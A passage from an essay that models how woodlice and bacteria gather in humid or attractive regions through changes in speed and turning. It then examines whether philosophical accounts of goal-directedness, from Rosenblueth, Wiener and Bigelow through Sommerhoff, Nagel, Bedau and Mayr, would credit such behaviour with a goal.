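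One complication for woodlice is that the even spread requires turns to take no time. Suppose that every turn takes a second, and that walkers run for ten seconds between turns in dry air but only one second in humid air. They are then moving for 91 per cent of their time in dry air and 50 per cent of their time in humid air, so about 65 per cent of them will be in the humid half. The pauses cause this gathering, just as resting does.

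The other is what "turning more" means. Gunn and colleagues originally defined klinokinesis by the rate of turning per second. In 1989 Simon Benhamou and Pierre Bovet redefined it by how winding the path is, and Codling and colleagues (Benhamou among them) think this made the subject much clearer. If a woodlouse slows from 10 to 2 mm/s but still turns once every ten seconds, it turns every 20 mm instead of every 100. Its path is more winding, although its turning rate hasn't changed. On either definition, the crowd forms because the woodlice move more slowly.

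### Comparing the air now with the air a moment ago

Walkers can gather if their turning depends on whether conditions are getting better or worse. Suppose humidity rises steadily from left to right and walkers move at a constant speed v. A walker reverses at rate a when the humidity around it is rising (heading right) and at rate b when it is falling (heading left).

As before, the flows in the two directions must be equal, so R = L. But now right-movers reverse at rate a and left-movers at rate b, and these no longer cancel. Over each millimetre, the rightward flow v × R gains b × L and loses a × R, which gives

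v × dR/dx = (b − a) × R.

The density is therefore proportional to exp((b − a)x/v), so it changes by the same percentage with every millimetre. If b is larger than a, it increases towards the humid end.

For example, walkers might move at 10 mm/s in a channel 200 mm long, reversing every five seconds on average when heading for the humid end (a = 0.2 per second) and every 3.3 seconds when heading for the dry end (b = 0.3 per second). Their density would then increase by about 1 per cent per millimetre towards the humid end, where it would be 7.4 times as high as at the dry end. The more humid half would hold 73 per cent of the walkers, or 88 per cent if a were only 0.1 per second.

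Singh, Sabhapandit and Kundu (2020), in *Run-and-Tumble particle in inhomogeneous media in one dimension*, derived the same exponential for a walker that moves along an endless line and reverses more often when heading away from a central point. Their formula closely matched a simulation with a million runs. They showed that walkers on an endless line keep spreading out if their reversal rates are equal in both directions. In a closed channel, the walls stop this spreading, and equal rates leave the walkers evenly distributed.

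The final pattern depends only on the difference between the two rates. *Run-and-tumble particle with saturating rates* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for a walker whose bias varies smoothly with position, where the underlying turning rate does not affect the density.

The physicist Mark Schnitzer published the more general result in 1993. As Cates reports it, the exponent contains the rate of tumbles, which are turns in a random direction. On a line, half of all tumbles leave the walker going the same way as before, so the reversal rate is half the tumble rate. With that substitution, Schnitzer's formula agrees with the one above.

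Benhamou and Bovet drew the corresponding distinction for animals. In their "absolute" mode, movement depends on the stimulus at the animal's location, while in their "differential" mode it depends on how the stimulus changed during the last step. Differential klinokinesis never involves choosing a direction, but Codling and colleagues say it can be up to 90 per cent as efficient as a pure taxis.

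Fraenkel and Gunn had seen that something like this was necessary. Their example was a flatworm that turns more often when the light gets brighter. Their explanation relied on the flatworm adapting to the new brightness, so that the extra turning dies away. An animal that adapts in this way responds to change, even though nothing in it calculates a difference.

A sluggish response can have a similar effect. Suppose that a walker turns more often in humid air, but reacts to the air it was in a moment ago. When it leaves humid air, it is still turning often, so it is likely to turn back. When it enters humid air, it is still running fairly straight, so it is likely to carry on in. This makes b larger than a, and the walkers gather in humid air. So the extra turning that Waloff measured could help to gather woodlice after all, if it lags behind the humidity. (For an animal that turns *less*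 in good conditions, the same lag would gather it in the wrong place.)

Gunn's observation that woodlice turn back from drier air is a more direct case. Suppose walkers keep the same speed everywhere, and four out of five of those that step into the dry half turn back at once. Equal numbers must still cross without turning back in each direction, so the humid half must have five times as many walkers heading for the border. This again puts 83 per cent of the walkers in the humid half.

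Woodlice change their speed and also turn back, and the two effects multiply. If they move at 10 mm/s in the dry half and 2 mm/s in the humid half, and four in five of those leaving the humid half turn back, the ratio of woodlice in the dry half to those in the humid half is 1:25, which puts 96 per cent in the humid half. *Migration and accumulation of bacteria with chemotaxis and chemokinesis* (2019) finds the same structure in a model of bacteria, where changes in speed and tumbling contribute separately to the stationary distribution.

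### How *E. coli* steers

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is the best-understood animal-like example of comparison over time. The cell is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims by rotating several whip-like filaments, each driven by a motor. When the motors turn one way, the filaments form a bundle that propels the cell fairly straight. When some or all of the motors turn the other way, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, then swims off in a new, nearly random direction.

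According to Cates, a typical run lasts about a second and covers about ten body lengths, and a tumble lasts about a tenth of a second. The cell can't control which direction it faces after a tumble, only how soon it tumbles.

A chemical circuit in the cell controls when it tumbles. In effect, the circuit subtracts slightly earlier concentrations of an attractive substance, such as food, from recent ones. Where the concentration is uniform, the two cancel, so the cell tumbles at its usual rate whether the concentration is high or low. If the concentration has risen, the circuit delays the next tumble. Runs towards the food therefore last longer, and the cell drifts that way.

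Cates uses a simplified version in which a falling concentration also makes the cell tumble sooner. Experiments suggest that real cells respond only to a rising concentration. This difference changes some results by a factor of two, but the cells still gather because b is larger than a.

The comparison is useful only because the cell moves in a fairly straight line, so that a change in concentration over time reflects a difference between two places. If the circuit compared concentrations over a period much longer than a run, the cell would have changed direction, and the result would have little to do with its current heading. If the period were much shorter, the change would be too small to distinguish from random fluctuations. Runs can't be very long either, because collisions with water molecules gradually rotate the cell. The period of comparison, the duration of a run and the time the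 water takes to turn the cell are all roughly similar.

If the concentration c does not change over time, these cells settle into a density proportional to exp(βc), where β measures how strongly they respond. The model in *Trapping of a run-and-tumble particle in an inhomogeneous domain* (2021) also has its highest density exactly where the concentration is highest. Speed does not affect the density here, because a slower cell meets a smaller change in concentration per second, so it has a smaller difference between a and b. Real *E. coli* respond to the logarithm of the concentration, so a doubling has the same effect in weak solutions as in strong ones.

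These formulas are approximations. *Persistence of direction increases the drift velocity of run and tumble chemotaxis* (2007) points out that Schnitzer's calculation made the tumble rate depend on the cell's current direction. A real cell's circuit still retains traces of the concentrations it met before its last tumble, when it may have been heading in a different direction. *Chemotaxis When Bacteria Remember* (2011) therefore replaces Schnitzer's model with one that includes this memory.

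Biologists call the bacterium's behaviour "chemotaxis", but Codling and colleagues classify it mainly as differential klinokinesis, because the stimulus affects when the cell turns, not which way. The behaviour shows that an organism can reliably climb a gradient without sensing the gradient's direction, as long as it retains a trace of conditions over the last second or so. Whether this gives the bacterium a goal is a separate question.

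### Walls, waiting and other assumptions

The ideal walkers bounce straight off the end walls, but real woodlice are strongly attracted to edges. If a walker instead stays at an end wall until it next happens to reverse, the turning rate matters again, and turning more in humid air can leave the humid half emptier than the dry half. For example, suppose each half is 100 mm long and walkers move at 10 mm/s everywhere, reversing on average every ten seconds in dry air and every second in humid air. They then wait an average of ten seconds at the dry wall but only one second at the humid wall, and the humid half ends up with 41 per cent of them.

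The calculation also assumes that a walker changes speed as soon as the humidity changes. If the walker takes a few seconds to speed up after leaving humid air, the crowd will extend onto the dry side of the border.

The turning rate doesn't affect where memoryless walkers end up, but it has a large effect on how soon they get there. *On the asymptotic behaviour of a run and tumble equation* (2021) proves that a population of bacteria responding to a fixed chemical gradient approaches a single stationary distribution exponentially fast, wherever the cells start. An exponential approach can still be slow, however. In the humid half of the chamber, walkers moving at 2 mm/s take roughly three minutes to spread through 100 mm if they reverse every ten seconds, and roughly half an hour if they reverse every second.

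Resting also slows movement between the halves. A walker that moves at 10 mm/s, but for only 1 per cent of the time, stays in the humid half for more than 30 minutes per visit. A class that counts its woodlice after ten minutes may therefore be recording where they first stopped.

Kinesis can also be slower to settle than taxis. *Stochastic Analysis of Taxis and Kinesis Properties of Colonial Protozoa* (2025) models colonies of single-celled organisms. Its kinesis simulations ran ten times as long as its taxis simulations, but individual colonies still matched the theory less well with kinesis.

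The model also leaves out woodlice's attraction to one another and how their responses change as they dry out. The 1/v rule is best read as a prediction of how much crowding the differences in speed alone would cause.

### What a snapshot of positions reveals

Four different rules, in a chamber with equal halves and instant turns, give these results:

| Rule | Speed when moving (dry, humid) | Share of time moving (dry, humid) | Turn back on entering dry air | Share in humid half |
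|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower in humid air | 10 mm/s, 2 mm/s | 100%, 100% | None | 83% |
| More rest in humid air | 10 mm/s, 10 mm/s | 90%, 18% | None | 83% |
| Turning back from dry air | 10 mm/s, 10 mm/s | 100%, 100% | Four in five | 83% |
| More turning in humid air, no memory | 10 mm/s, 10 mm/s | 100%, 100% | None | 50% |

A photograph of the settled chamber doesn't show which of the first three rules the animals followed. It would also look the same whether they followed the last rule or didn't respond to humidity at all, so an even split doesn't show that they are insensitive to humidity.

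A more detailed map of positions wouldn't solve the problem, because we can explain any pattern of density by supposing that walkers move half as fast wherever they are twice as dense. Even the exponential pattern that comes from comparison over time could come from walkers that compare nothing and move more slowly the closer they are to the humid end.

The positions of woodlice are more informative when we also measure how they move. If their speeds and rests in uniformly dry and uniformly humid air predict that 83 per cent of them will be in the humid half of a chamber, but 97 per cent are, something else must be increasing the number there. They may be turning back at the border or settling next to each other.

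An animal's path is even better evidence of which movement rule it follows. *Computational and experimental insights into the chemosensory navigation of Aedes aegypti* reports a study of mosquito larvae that gather near food. The researchers expected the larvae to steer towards the smell. They took six measures from the larvae's tracks and checked which ones varied with the larvae's preferences. The tracks were most consistent with larvae changing only their speed, in response to the conditions where they were.

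## Is reliably reaching an end state enough for having it as a goal?

Woodlice gather in humid air from almost any starting point, and simple movement rules can explain how. Some philosophers and scientists would say this might be enough to give woodlice a goal. They tried to define goals by what a system does, or by how its parts work together, so that one definition would fit a torpedo, a kidney and a person. If one of their definitions is right, we could watch and disturb a woodlouse to find out whether it has humid places as a goal, without asking what it represents or how its ancestors evolved.

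None of them thought that reliably reaching an end state was enough to have it as a goal, since raindrops reach the ocean without having that goal. They disagreed about what else a goal requires.

### Feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) was the most influential early attempt to define purposeful behaviour. It classifies behaviour by looking only at how an object affects its surroundings and how they affect it. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy, so a walking woodlouse is active and a thrown stone is passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a goal, which is a final condition where the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. The movement of a torpedo that homes in on a ship is purposeful by this definition. A clock's movement is not, although people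 make clocks for a purpose, because it doesn't lead to any particular final condition.

The three admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they were more precise about how purposeful systems work. In negative feedback, the gap between an object's present state and its goal controls what it does next. The torpedo, for example, corrects its course using signals from the target ship. They thought that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some point, though not necessarily during the movement. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that nothing it sees after it starts can change the strike.

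A woodlouse in the middle of the dry half gets no signal from the humid half and can respond only to the air around it. That air affects how fast it walks, and walking changes which air is around it, so there is a feedback loop. If the goal is "humid enough" air, we can even treat dryness as the error, since the animal walks faster when the air is drier.

In a thermostat or a torpedo, the error produces a correction that makes the error smaller. If a room is too cold, the heater warms it. But a woodlouse running in the dry half may just as easily go deeper into it as out of it. The error, in this case dryness, controls how much the animal moves, but not whether the movement takes it somewhere more humid. Woodlice end up in humid places only because they slow down or stop once they get there.

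A woodlouse running about in dry air is less like a thermostat than like someone searching for a dropped key in a dark field. That search has a goal, so the lack of a corrective signal doesn't show that the woodlouse has none. But it does make the woodlouse a poor fit for the 1943 classification, which treats "random" as another word for "purposeless". Although a woodlouse may run in nearly random directions, where it slows down isn't random. Rosenblueth and colleagues did include simple organisms, but their example was an amoeba that follows the source it reacts to, and a woodlouse in dry air isn't following anything.

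### What the movement is correlated with

Gerd Sommerhoff's 1950 book *Analytical Biology* offered a more exact test, which he called "directive correlation". It is meant to separate a response that fits its circumstances from one that is merely lucky. It uses four variables:

- C is some state of affairs at an early time, t₀.
- R is the system's response at a later time, t₁.
- E is the state of the environment, also at t₁.
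- G is an outcome at a still later time, t₂.

R is directively correlated with E in respect of G if there is a range of values that C could have had, such that:

1. any change in C within that range would have changed both R and E; and
2. the new R and the new E would still have matched, where matching pairs lead to G and mismatched pairs do not.

Sommerhoff's later example is a chicken pecking at a grain. Here C is where the grain lands, E is where it lies when the chicken pecks, R is where the chicken aims, and G is the beak hitting the grain. If the grain had landed further left, the chicken would have aimed further left. A mechanical chicken that always pecks the same spot will also hit a grain that happens to be there. Someone who saw only one peck might not tell the two chickens apart, but the mechanical one would have missed if the grain had landed elsewhere.

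If the response is a pure kinesis, a woodlouse in the middle of the dry half would have had the same heading even if the experimenter had put the humid air on the other side. With arrival in the humid half as the goal, its heading is therefore not directively correlated with the position of the humid air.

The woodlouse's speed gives a different result. Let R be how fast it walks, E whether the air around it is dry or humid, and C where it was a moment ago. If C had been different, the woodlouse might have been in different air, and it would then have walked at a different speed. The matching pairs are fast in dry air and slow in humid air, which makes visits to dry air short and visits to humid air long. Sommerhoff's second condition strictly requires the matching pairs to guarantee that the animal will be in humid air at any given moment, and these pairs don't. But if we relax the condition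 so that they only have to make G more likely, the woodlouse's speed meets it.

Turning back from drier air is a better case for having humid places as goals. When a woodlouse has just crossed into drier air, the humid air is behind it, and it turns back that way. If it had left the humid air heading the opposite way, the humid air would have been in the opposite direction, and the woodlouse would have turned in that direction instead. For a moment, its heading itself is directively correlated with the position of the humid air.

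Steering away from light can also pass Sommerhoff's test. Let C be the position of a stone that shades the ground and keeps it damp. If the stone had been somewhere else, the damp patch would have been too, and a woodlouse steering towards shade would have gone there. By this test, its steering is directed at reaching the damp patch, even if it can't sense damp. In a laboratory with a lamp and no stone, the correlation between shade and damp disappears.

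So the textbook response, running in dry air and slowing in humid air, is correlated only with the air the animal is already in. If this response gives the woodlouse a goal, that goal is to be in humid air, and no particular humid place could be the goal.

### Many routes and many corrections

In a 1953 book, the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite relied on a single idea, *plasticity*. Behaviour is plastic if it reaches the same end state from different starting points and by different routes. Braithwaite considered all the sets of surroundings in which an animal in a given state would reach the end state, and called this collection the "variancy". If the variancy has more than one member, the behaviour is plastic.

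Woodlice easily pass the test of plasticity, because they can reach a damp patch whether it is to the left or the right, near or far, in the open or behind an obstacle. Their movements are partly random, so they are never guaranteed to arrive, but in many of these arrangements they very likely will. But raindrops are plastic too, because they reach the ocean from many places and by many routes.

Ernest Nagel also required *persistence*, which means getting back on course after a disturbance through compensating changes inside the system. In Tugby's account of Nagel's analysis, a "primary variation" is a change in one part of a system that would take the system out of a state G if nothing else changed. The system is "directively organized" towards G if its other parts then change in a way that keeps it in G or brings it back. For example, after someone drinks a lot of water, the kidneys remove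 water from the blood faster, and the blood's water content stays near 90 per cent.

In a main variation of his experiment with two joined cylinders, Wilson swapped the air supplies. Woodlice that had been resting in humid air were suddenly in completely dry air, and had to move to get back to humid air. They ran, and nearly all of them soon changed cylinders. A woodlouse also starts moving again when someone moves it from a damp patch to dry air.

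But woodlice compensate for only some disturbances. They compensate for being in dry air, but not for being turned round. The main example in *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) is a falcon, which changes course when its prey does. If someone turns the falcon away from its prey, it will turn back, whereas a woodlouse that is turned round while running in dry air may keep running in the new direction, because it had no course to return to.

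Something can also reliably reach an end state without having it as a goal. For example, a driver might keep circling a 10-kilometre ring road where the speed limit is 20 km/h for the two kilometres through a village and 80 km/h elsewhere. Driving at those limits, the driver spends six minutes of each lap in the village and six minutes outside it, so half of the driving time is spent on a fifth of the road. Wherever the car starts, it reaches the village, and when it leaves, it speeds up, which gets it back sooner. This behaviour is plastic and looks persistent, but the driver is only obeying the speed limit and has no interest in the village.

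Nagel could reply that the driver's acceleration is not compensation, because the driver doesn't accelerate in order to get back to the village. That seems right, but we were trying to find out whether woodlice run in order to get into humid air, and the pattern of speeds is the same whether they do or not. We would need to know something else about the driver and the woodlouse, such as why they have these habits.

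### The marble in the bowl

The best-known counterexample, a marble in a bowl, is simpler than the driver. The marble comes to rest at the bottom from any starting point inside the bowl, and it returns there after a push. It is therefore plastic and persistent, but hardly anyone thinks it has a goal.

Nagel tried to exclude the marble with a further condition, *orthogonality*. Within limits, the value of one variable controlling a goal-directed system must not fix the value of another at the same moment. The marble fails this condition because its distance from the bottom fixes the force that pulls it back. Nagel contrasted the marble with the governor of a steam engine, a pair of spinning arms that reduces the steam supply when the engine runs too fast. The engine's speed and the arms' position depend on each other only because someone connected the governor to the engine. If you disconnect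 it, any speed is compatible with any position of the arms.

Woodlice seem to be like the governor in this respect. Their speed depends on humidity only because of how the living animal works. No law of physics makes legs move faster in dry air, and a dead woodlouse stays still at any humidity.

In *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), Mark Bedau argued that no version of this condition works. He examined six conditions, some readings of Nagel's clause and others attempts to repair it. The table adds how a woodlouse would fare under each.

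| Condition for having a goal | Bedau's objection | Woodlouse |
|---|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature would pass | Passes: humidity and light both affect it |
| At least two independent restoring forces | A steel pendulum above a magnet would pass | Passes: it runs and it turns back |
| The restoring forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles that control the blood's water would fail | Fails, if running and turning back respond to the air separately |
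| Disturbances and restoring forces are independent | Most systems that really have goals would fail | Fails: drier air makes it run faster |
| They are independent except for the balance that the system itself creates | The marble would pass, because breaking the bowl destroys the balance | Passes |
| The causal link between them is not simple and direct | A sufficiently complicated pendulum would pass | Probably passes: the link runs through senses, nerves and muscles |

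Bedau describes a complicated pendulum that hangs from a balloon by a rubber band, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the band's temperature. The link between disturbance and restoring force is very indirect, but the pendulum still has no goal.

The woodlouse meets four of the six conditions, but a pendulum or a marble meets each of those four too. It fails the other two, but so do the kidneys and muscles. These conditions therefore give us almost no reason to decide either way about the woodlouse.

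One response is to accept that the marble has a goal. Tugby points out that Braithwaite and Nagel thought directive organisation comes in degrees, so a marble could be goal-directed to a very small degree and a homing missile to a much larger one. Nagel resisted this conclusion because the word "goal" would no longer distinguish anything if nearly every process had one. Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree avoids some of this problem, but it requires a scale. If the scale counts the kinds of disturbance a system can compensate for, woodlice would rank well above marbles, because they recover from being moved, from changes in the air and sometimes from their shelter drying out. Anyone who accepts this scale should probably say that, to some degree, woodlice have humid air as a goal and the driver has the village as a goal.

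Bedau instead thinks that the marble lacks a goal because its movement does no good to anything. Suppose that an animal had a balance organ made of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. The marble would roll as before, but it would also help the animal to stay upright and be part of a goal-directed system. So adding value can make a system goal-directed when adding complexity does not. By "good" Bedau means good for something that has interests of its own. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but the water that keeps a whirlpool going in a draining bath is not good for the whirlpool.

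Woodlice clearly benefit from getting out of dry air, which distinguishes their behaviour from the marble's and from the driver's visits to the village. But Bedau offers value only as a necessary condition, so this benefit doesn't prove that the woodlouse has a goal. It also doesn't identify the goal, because the animal benefits from being in humid air, from losing less water and from staying alive. The condition must also apply to kinds of behaviour rather than to single occasions. Otherwise Allee's woodlice, which ran about in uniformly dry air until they died, would have had no goal, while animals running in the same way near a damp patch could have had one.

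### Guidance by a field

A more recent theory explains goal-directedness by something outside the animal. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, hold that a goal-directed entity moves within a larger physical structure, a "field", that guides it. A torpedo moves within the sound from a ship, and a bacterium within a chemical gradient. They treat plasticity and persistence as signs of goal-directedness, not as its definition, and attribute both to the field. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, explain that the field covers a large area, so it can guide an entity that starts anywhere within it or strays from its path. A thrown ball that a gust of wind knocks off course has no such field to bring it back.

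They count a bacterium that runs and tumbles like *E. coli* as directed up a chemical gradient, even though the gradient affects only how long the runs last. The direction of each run is "free" of the field in their sense, so they don't require the field to set the direction of every movement.

This suggests that field theory may also apply to woodlice, whose movements depend on the surrounding air without getting a direction from it. But a bacterium's runs get longer when conditions improve along its path, so its response depends on its direction of travel, unlike that of a woodlouse that only changes speed. In an ideal chamber with a sharp border, the air throughout the dry half is also exactly as it would be if there were no humid half. Although the field as a whole determines where the animals collect, nothing in it guides an individual until it crosses the border.

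McShea and Babcock also describe a dung beetle that uses the Milky Way to roll its ball in a straight line away from the dung pile, so that other beetles are less likely to steal it. The Milky Way guides the beetle but is not its goal. The woodlouse that reaches damp ground by steering away from light is similar. In such cases the field that guides the animal doesn't identify its goal, so we need another reason to say that the beetle's goal is to get away from its rivals, or that the woodlouse's goal is dampness and not darkness.

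Field theory doesn't exclude simple physical cases either. Babcock and McShea say that gravity directs a billiard ball down into a pocket. By that standard, gravity also directs a marble to the bottom of a bowl.

### Attractors

Francis Heylighen (2023) instead explained goals using attractors. An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, that a system tends towards, and its *basin* is the set of starting states from which the system gets there. According to the summary in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026), Heylighen proposed that a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances don't push it out of the basin. He excludes the marble by considering only systems far from equilibrium, roughly those that need a continuing supply of energy.

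*Goal-directedness*, an earlier Principia Cybernetica Web entry by Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, gives a similar reason for excluding it. A merely stable system returns to its equilibrium without doing any work, whereas a goal-directed system must intervene to reach a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium.

Woodlice use energy to walk, so they meet this condition. It is less clear what the attractor is. In the simple model, each walker keeps leaving the humid half, so no walker settles there. Only the share of walkers in each half settles. That share describes a crowd, or how one walker divides its time over a long period, and it would be odd to say that a walker's goal is to spend 83 per cent of its time somewhere. If woodlice stopped for good as soon as they reached humid air, being in humid air would be an attractor for each of them, but real woodlice fall somewhere between that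 case and the simple model.

The energy condition doesn't exclude the driver either, because the car burns fuel and the driver ends up spending a steady share of the time in the village and the rest on the open road.

Cool and colleagues object to the energy condition for a different reason. They study Lenia, a computer simulation in which patterns of active cells, which they call creatures, hold their shape while moving across a grid. They put four kinds of creature into ten environments containing regions from which no information could reach them, and started each creature in 360 different directions. Three of the four kinds tended to turn away from these regions, although nobody had designed them to. The fourth usually died when it met one. Nothing in Lenia corresponds to energy, so Heylighen's condition would exclude these creatures however well they coped. Cool and colleagues would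 prefer a single scale that includes both these creatures and the marble.

They explain turning away from damage as a side effect of a creature recovering its shape. The creature can have the same shape whichever way it faces, so its heading is free to change, and recovering from damage on one side often leaves it facing away from the cause. Similarly, a woodlouse might keep the amount of water in its body within limits while its position is free to change. On the attractor account, its goal would then be to have a certain amount of water in its body, and humid places would only be where it usually ends up when it reaches that goal.

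In 2012 the philosopher Michael Trestman proposed another account of this kind, based on what he called "coherent dynamical convergence". The account is purely causal, and it separates having a goal from representing one and from having an evolutionary function. A woodlouse could therefore have an "implicit" goal with nothing inside it that stands for humid air. If coherence means that different responses work together towards one result, the best evidence for it in woodlice is that drying out changes their responses to humidity and to light in ways that both favour damp places. This is better evidence of coherence than the speed rule.

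### Too many goals

The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing comes out. Its behaviour so far would be the same if it were waiting for a bird. Defining the goal as whatever the cat would chase creates a different problem. As Tugby reports the example, the cat would go after a mouse if one appeared, but it would also go after a bowl of cream, and it doesn't follow that it was crouching there to get cream.

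A woodlouse that runs across dry ground and stops under a damp stone has reached humid air, darkness, contact with a surface and perhaps other woodlice, all at once. It is also losing less water. Its stopping there doesn't show which of these was the goal. Experiments can separate some of them, but they might show that any one of several would make a woodlouse stop, just as the cat would go after either a mouse or cream.

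One could reply that woodlice have several goals, as animals often do. This is reasonable as a description of woodlice in general, but we still don't know which goal a particular run was directed at, or whether that question has an answer.

### Goals that nothing reaches

An account that relies on an animal's success also has trouble explaining how an animal can have a goal it fails to reach. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that chases a moving light but overcorrects, so that it swings further and further to each side and misses. It seems to have the light as its goal even if it never gets there. The problem is harder when the goal doesn't exist, as with the salmon whose stream has dried up, because there can't be several routes to a missing stream or signals coming from it.

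Woodlice are an easier case than torpedoes, because the signal that controls a woodlouse's speed comes from the air around it and is the same whether or not there is humid air nearby. Allee's animals could therefore have had the goal of being in humid air even though there was none to find, as long as the goal was humid air in general and not a particular patch of it. But their behavior doesn't show that they had this goal, because frantic running that ends in death is compatible with almost any goal, or with none.

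The usual repair is to ask what an animal would have done in other circumstances, but Tugby shows how this can go wrong. We might say that Allee's woodlice had humid air as a goal because they would have ended up in it if some had been within reach. But suppose a cat was waiting for a mouse, and if one had appeared, the cat's owner would have offered it salmon at that moment. The cat wouldn't have caught the mouse, even though it was waiting for one. Similarly, even if humid air had been within reach, a woodlouse might have met a cluster of other woodlice first and stopped there.

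Adding "provided that nothing gets in the way" to the claim that a woodlouse will reach humid air doesn't help us tell whether humid air is its goal. If the condition excludes anything that could keep the woodlouse out of humid air, the claim is trivially true. If it excludes only things that would interfere with the woodlouse's goal, we have to know the goal already.

Philosophers have had the same difficulty in defining properties such as fragility, since someone could always catch a fragile glass before it breaks. One proposal requires only that the glass would break in a large enough proportion of cases. A similar definition of having a goal would suit woodlice, which reach humid air only with some probability. It would still not exclude the driver, who would reach the village in nearly every case. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property that we can't define in other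 terms, and that it explains what an animal would do rather than consisting in what the animal would do. If so, watching woodlice could at best give us evidence that they have this property.

### Definition or evidence?

Okasha concludes that attempts to define goals in this way "have arguably failed". No version does all three of the things required, which are to exclude the marble, pick out one goal for each process, and allow for goals that are never reached or don't exist. He thinks the basic problem is that a system's behaviour doesn't determine what its goal is, if it has one. He also points out that plasticity and persistence don't describe people very well. People often give up or change their minds, yet nobody doubts that they have goals.

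He sees two ways forward. One is to look for something inside the animal, most plausibly a representation of the goal. The other is to accept that a tadpole becoming a frog, a salamander regrowing a leg and a salmon swimming home have little in common except that they seem purposeful to us. Psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see purposes even where there are none. Perhaps woodlice gathering on damp paper only look to us as if they have reached a goal.

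The driver example is another reason to reject these definitions, but the behaviour they describe can still be evidence of a goal. Okasha criticises Nagel for confusing what makes something goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. Babcock and McShea avoid this confusion by treating plasticity and persistence as signs of goal-directedness. That woodlice reach humid air by many routes is weak evidence that they have it as a goal, because raindrops and drivers do something similar. That they run in dry air and slow down in humid air is not much better, because the driver's speed follows the same pattern. Turning back at the border is stronger evidence, because the turn depends on where the humid air is, and the driver never turns back on leaving the village. It is not conclusive, though, since a marble that has rolled up the side of its bowl also comes back down.

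## Does evolution or learning give the behaviour a goal, and which one?

Woodlice probably slow down in humid air because doing so kept earlier woodlice from drying out, and those woodlice left more young. If so, the time that woodlice spend in humid air is part of the reason they move as they do. The driver on the ring road, by contrast, slows down in the village only because of the speed limit, and would do so even if time there were useless. A history like that of the woodlice can give behaviour a function, and some philosophers think that a history of selection or learning can also give it a goal.

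### Success without a goal

On the selected-effects account, a trait's function also sets a standard of success, so a heart that no longer pumps has failed. Butlin (2022) points out in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that a glacier, by contrast, changes its surroundings but can't succeed or fail at anything.

Not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. Butlin borrows the philosopher Christopher Boorse's example of a hose that keeps leaking gas because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it. Nobody would say that the leak's function is to poison people. Butlin therefore follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who accepts two kinds of history, natural selection and learning from feedback, as sources of functions.

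The experiments on woodlice show that the response to humidity is useful now, which is only indirect evidence that natural selection favoured it. Drying out might make a woodlouse's nerves and muscles more active just as a by-product of their chemistry. Even then, the extra activity could have a function if it had helped earlier woodlice to survive. Allen and Bekoff, in *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior*, would not call the response *designed* for that function, because they reserve the word for traits that natural selection has gradually modified to do the job better. For example, scratching fleas is one function of a dog's paws, but the paws are not designed for it unless they are specially adapted to it. The best sign that the woodlouse's response is more than a by-product is that *Oniscus asellus* tends to move towards light after drying out, a change of direction that a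 general increase in activity would not explain.

An animal can fall short of the standard even if nothing in it is broken. Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Biological Mistake Theory and the Question of Function*, give the example of a broody hen that tries to hatch a golf ball. The hen is healthy, and hens can't tell golf balls from eggs, but it has still made a mistake. A woodlouse that settled under a dark but dry piece of cardboard would be making a similar mistake. Allee's woodlice, which ran about in uniformly dry air until they died, are a harder case because it is difficult to say what they should have done instead.

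But something can have a standard of success without having a goal. A heart can pump well or badly, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, and in his view only agents have goals. Like a heartbeat, a woodlouse's change of speed might be useful to the animal without being a way for the animal to pursue a goal.

### An evolved program

In *The Idea of Teleology*, Ernst Mayr (1992) defines goal-directed processes as those that owe their goal-directedness to a program, meaning "coded or prearranged information" that controls a process and leads it towards a goal. He thought that rivers and falling stones lack such a program. Because the program exists before the behaviour starts, it can cause the behaviour in the ordinary way.

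In a "closed" program, the DNA contains the complete instructions. Mayr thought that most instinctive behaviour in insects and lower invertebrates works like this, and he would presumably have included a woodlouse's response to humidity. Experience can add to the instructions in an "open" program. For example, a gosling inherits a tendency to follow its parent but has to learn which animal to follow.

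Rivers also have endpoints, but Mayr denied that they have goals, because a river reaches the ocean through natural laws alone, just as hot iron cools until it has no more heat to lose. He thought that negative feedback makes a process more precise but not goal-directed, and that what matters is that something in the animal starts the process. This helps the case that woodlice have goals, because they get no such feedback in the middle of the dry half.

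Okasha reviews several objections to this view from Ernest Nagel, who defined goals by how a system's parts work together. Nagel found the idea of an open program obscure. He also thought Mayr's definition included too much, because the knee-jerk reflex is programmed but doesn't seem to have a goal. Mayr replied that some reflexes do have goals, such as the blink that protects an eye from an approaching object. He thought the knee jerk was probably just an irrelevant property of certain nerves, as heart sounds are of the heart.

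Nagel also argued that Mayr could not consistently exclude automatic processes such as radioactive decay and still include the workings of a clock. Mayr had once counted some human artefacts, even loaded dice, as goal-directed, but by 1992 he regarded them as only analogies. His later view answers the objection about clocks, but it also means that homing torpedoes and thermostats don't literally have goals.

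Nagel's main objection to Mayr's view was that we can't observe the program, so we must be judging whether a process has a goal in some other way. Okasha thinks this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. He rejects Mayr's view for a different reason. Whether a gene is active often depends on conditions around it, so he doubts that the genome is a fixed set of instructions that starts and controls behaviour, and he considers the "program" a metaphor at best.

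Mayr also held that a program contains a blueprint of the goal as well as instructions for using it, and such a blueprint is hard to find in woodlice. "Walk fast in dry air and slowly in humid air" is an instruction, but it doesn't describe the animal settled in a humid place. Saying that the blueprint is implicit, and that the goal is wherever the instructions lead, would count too much as a blueprint. The speed limits on the ring road would then contain a blueprint of the village, because cars collect where they have to slow down.

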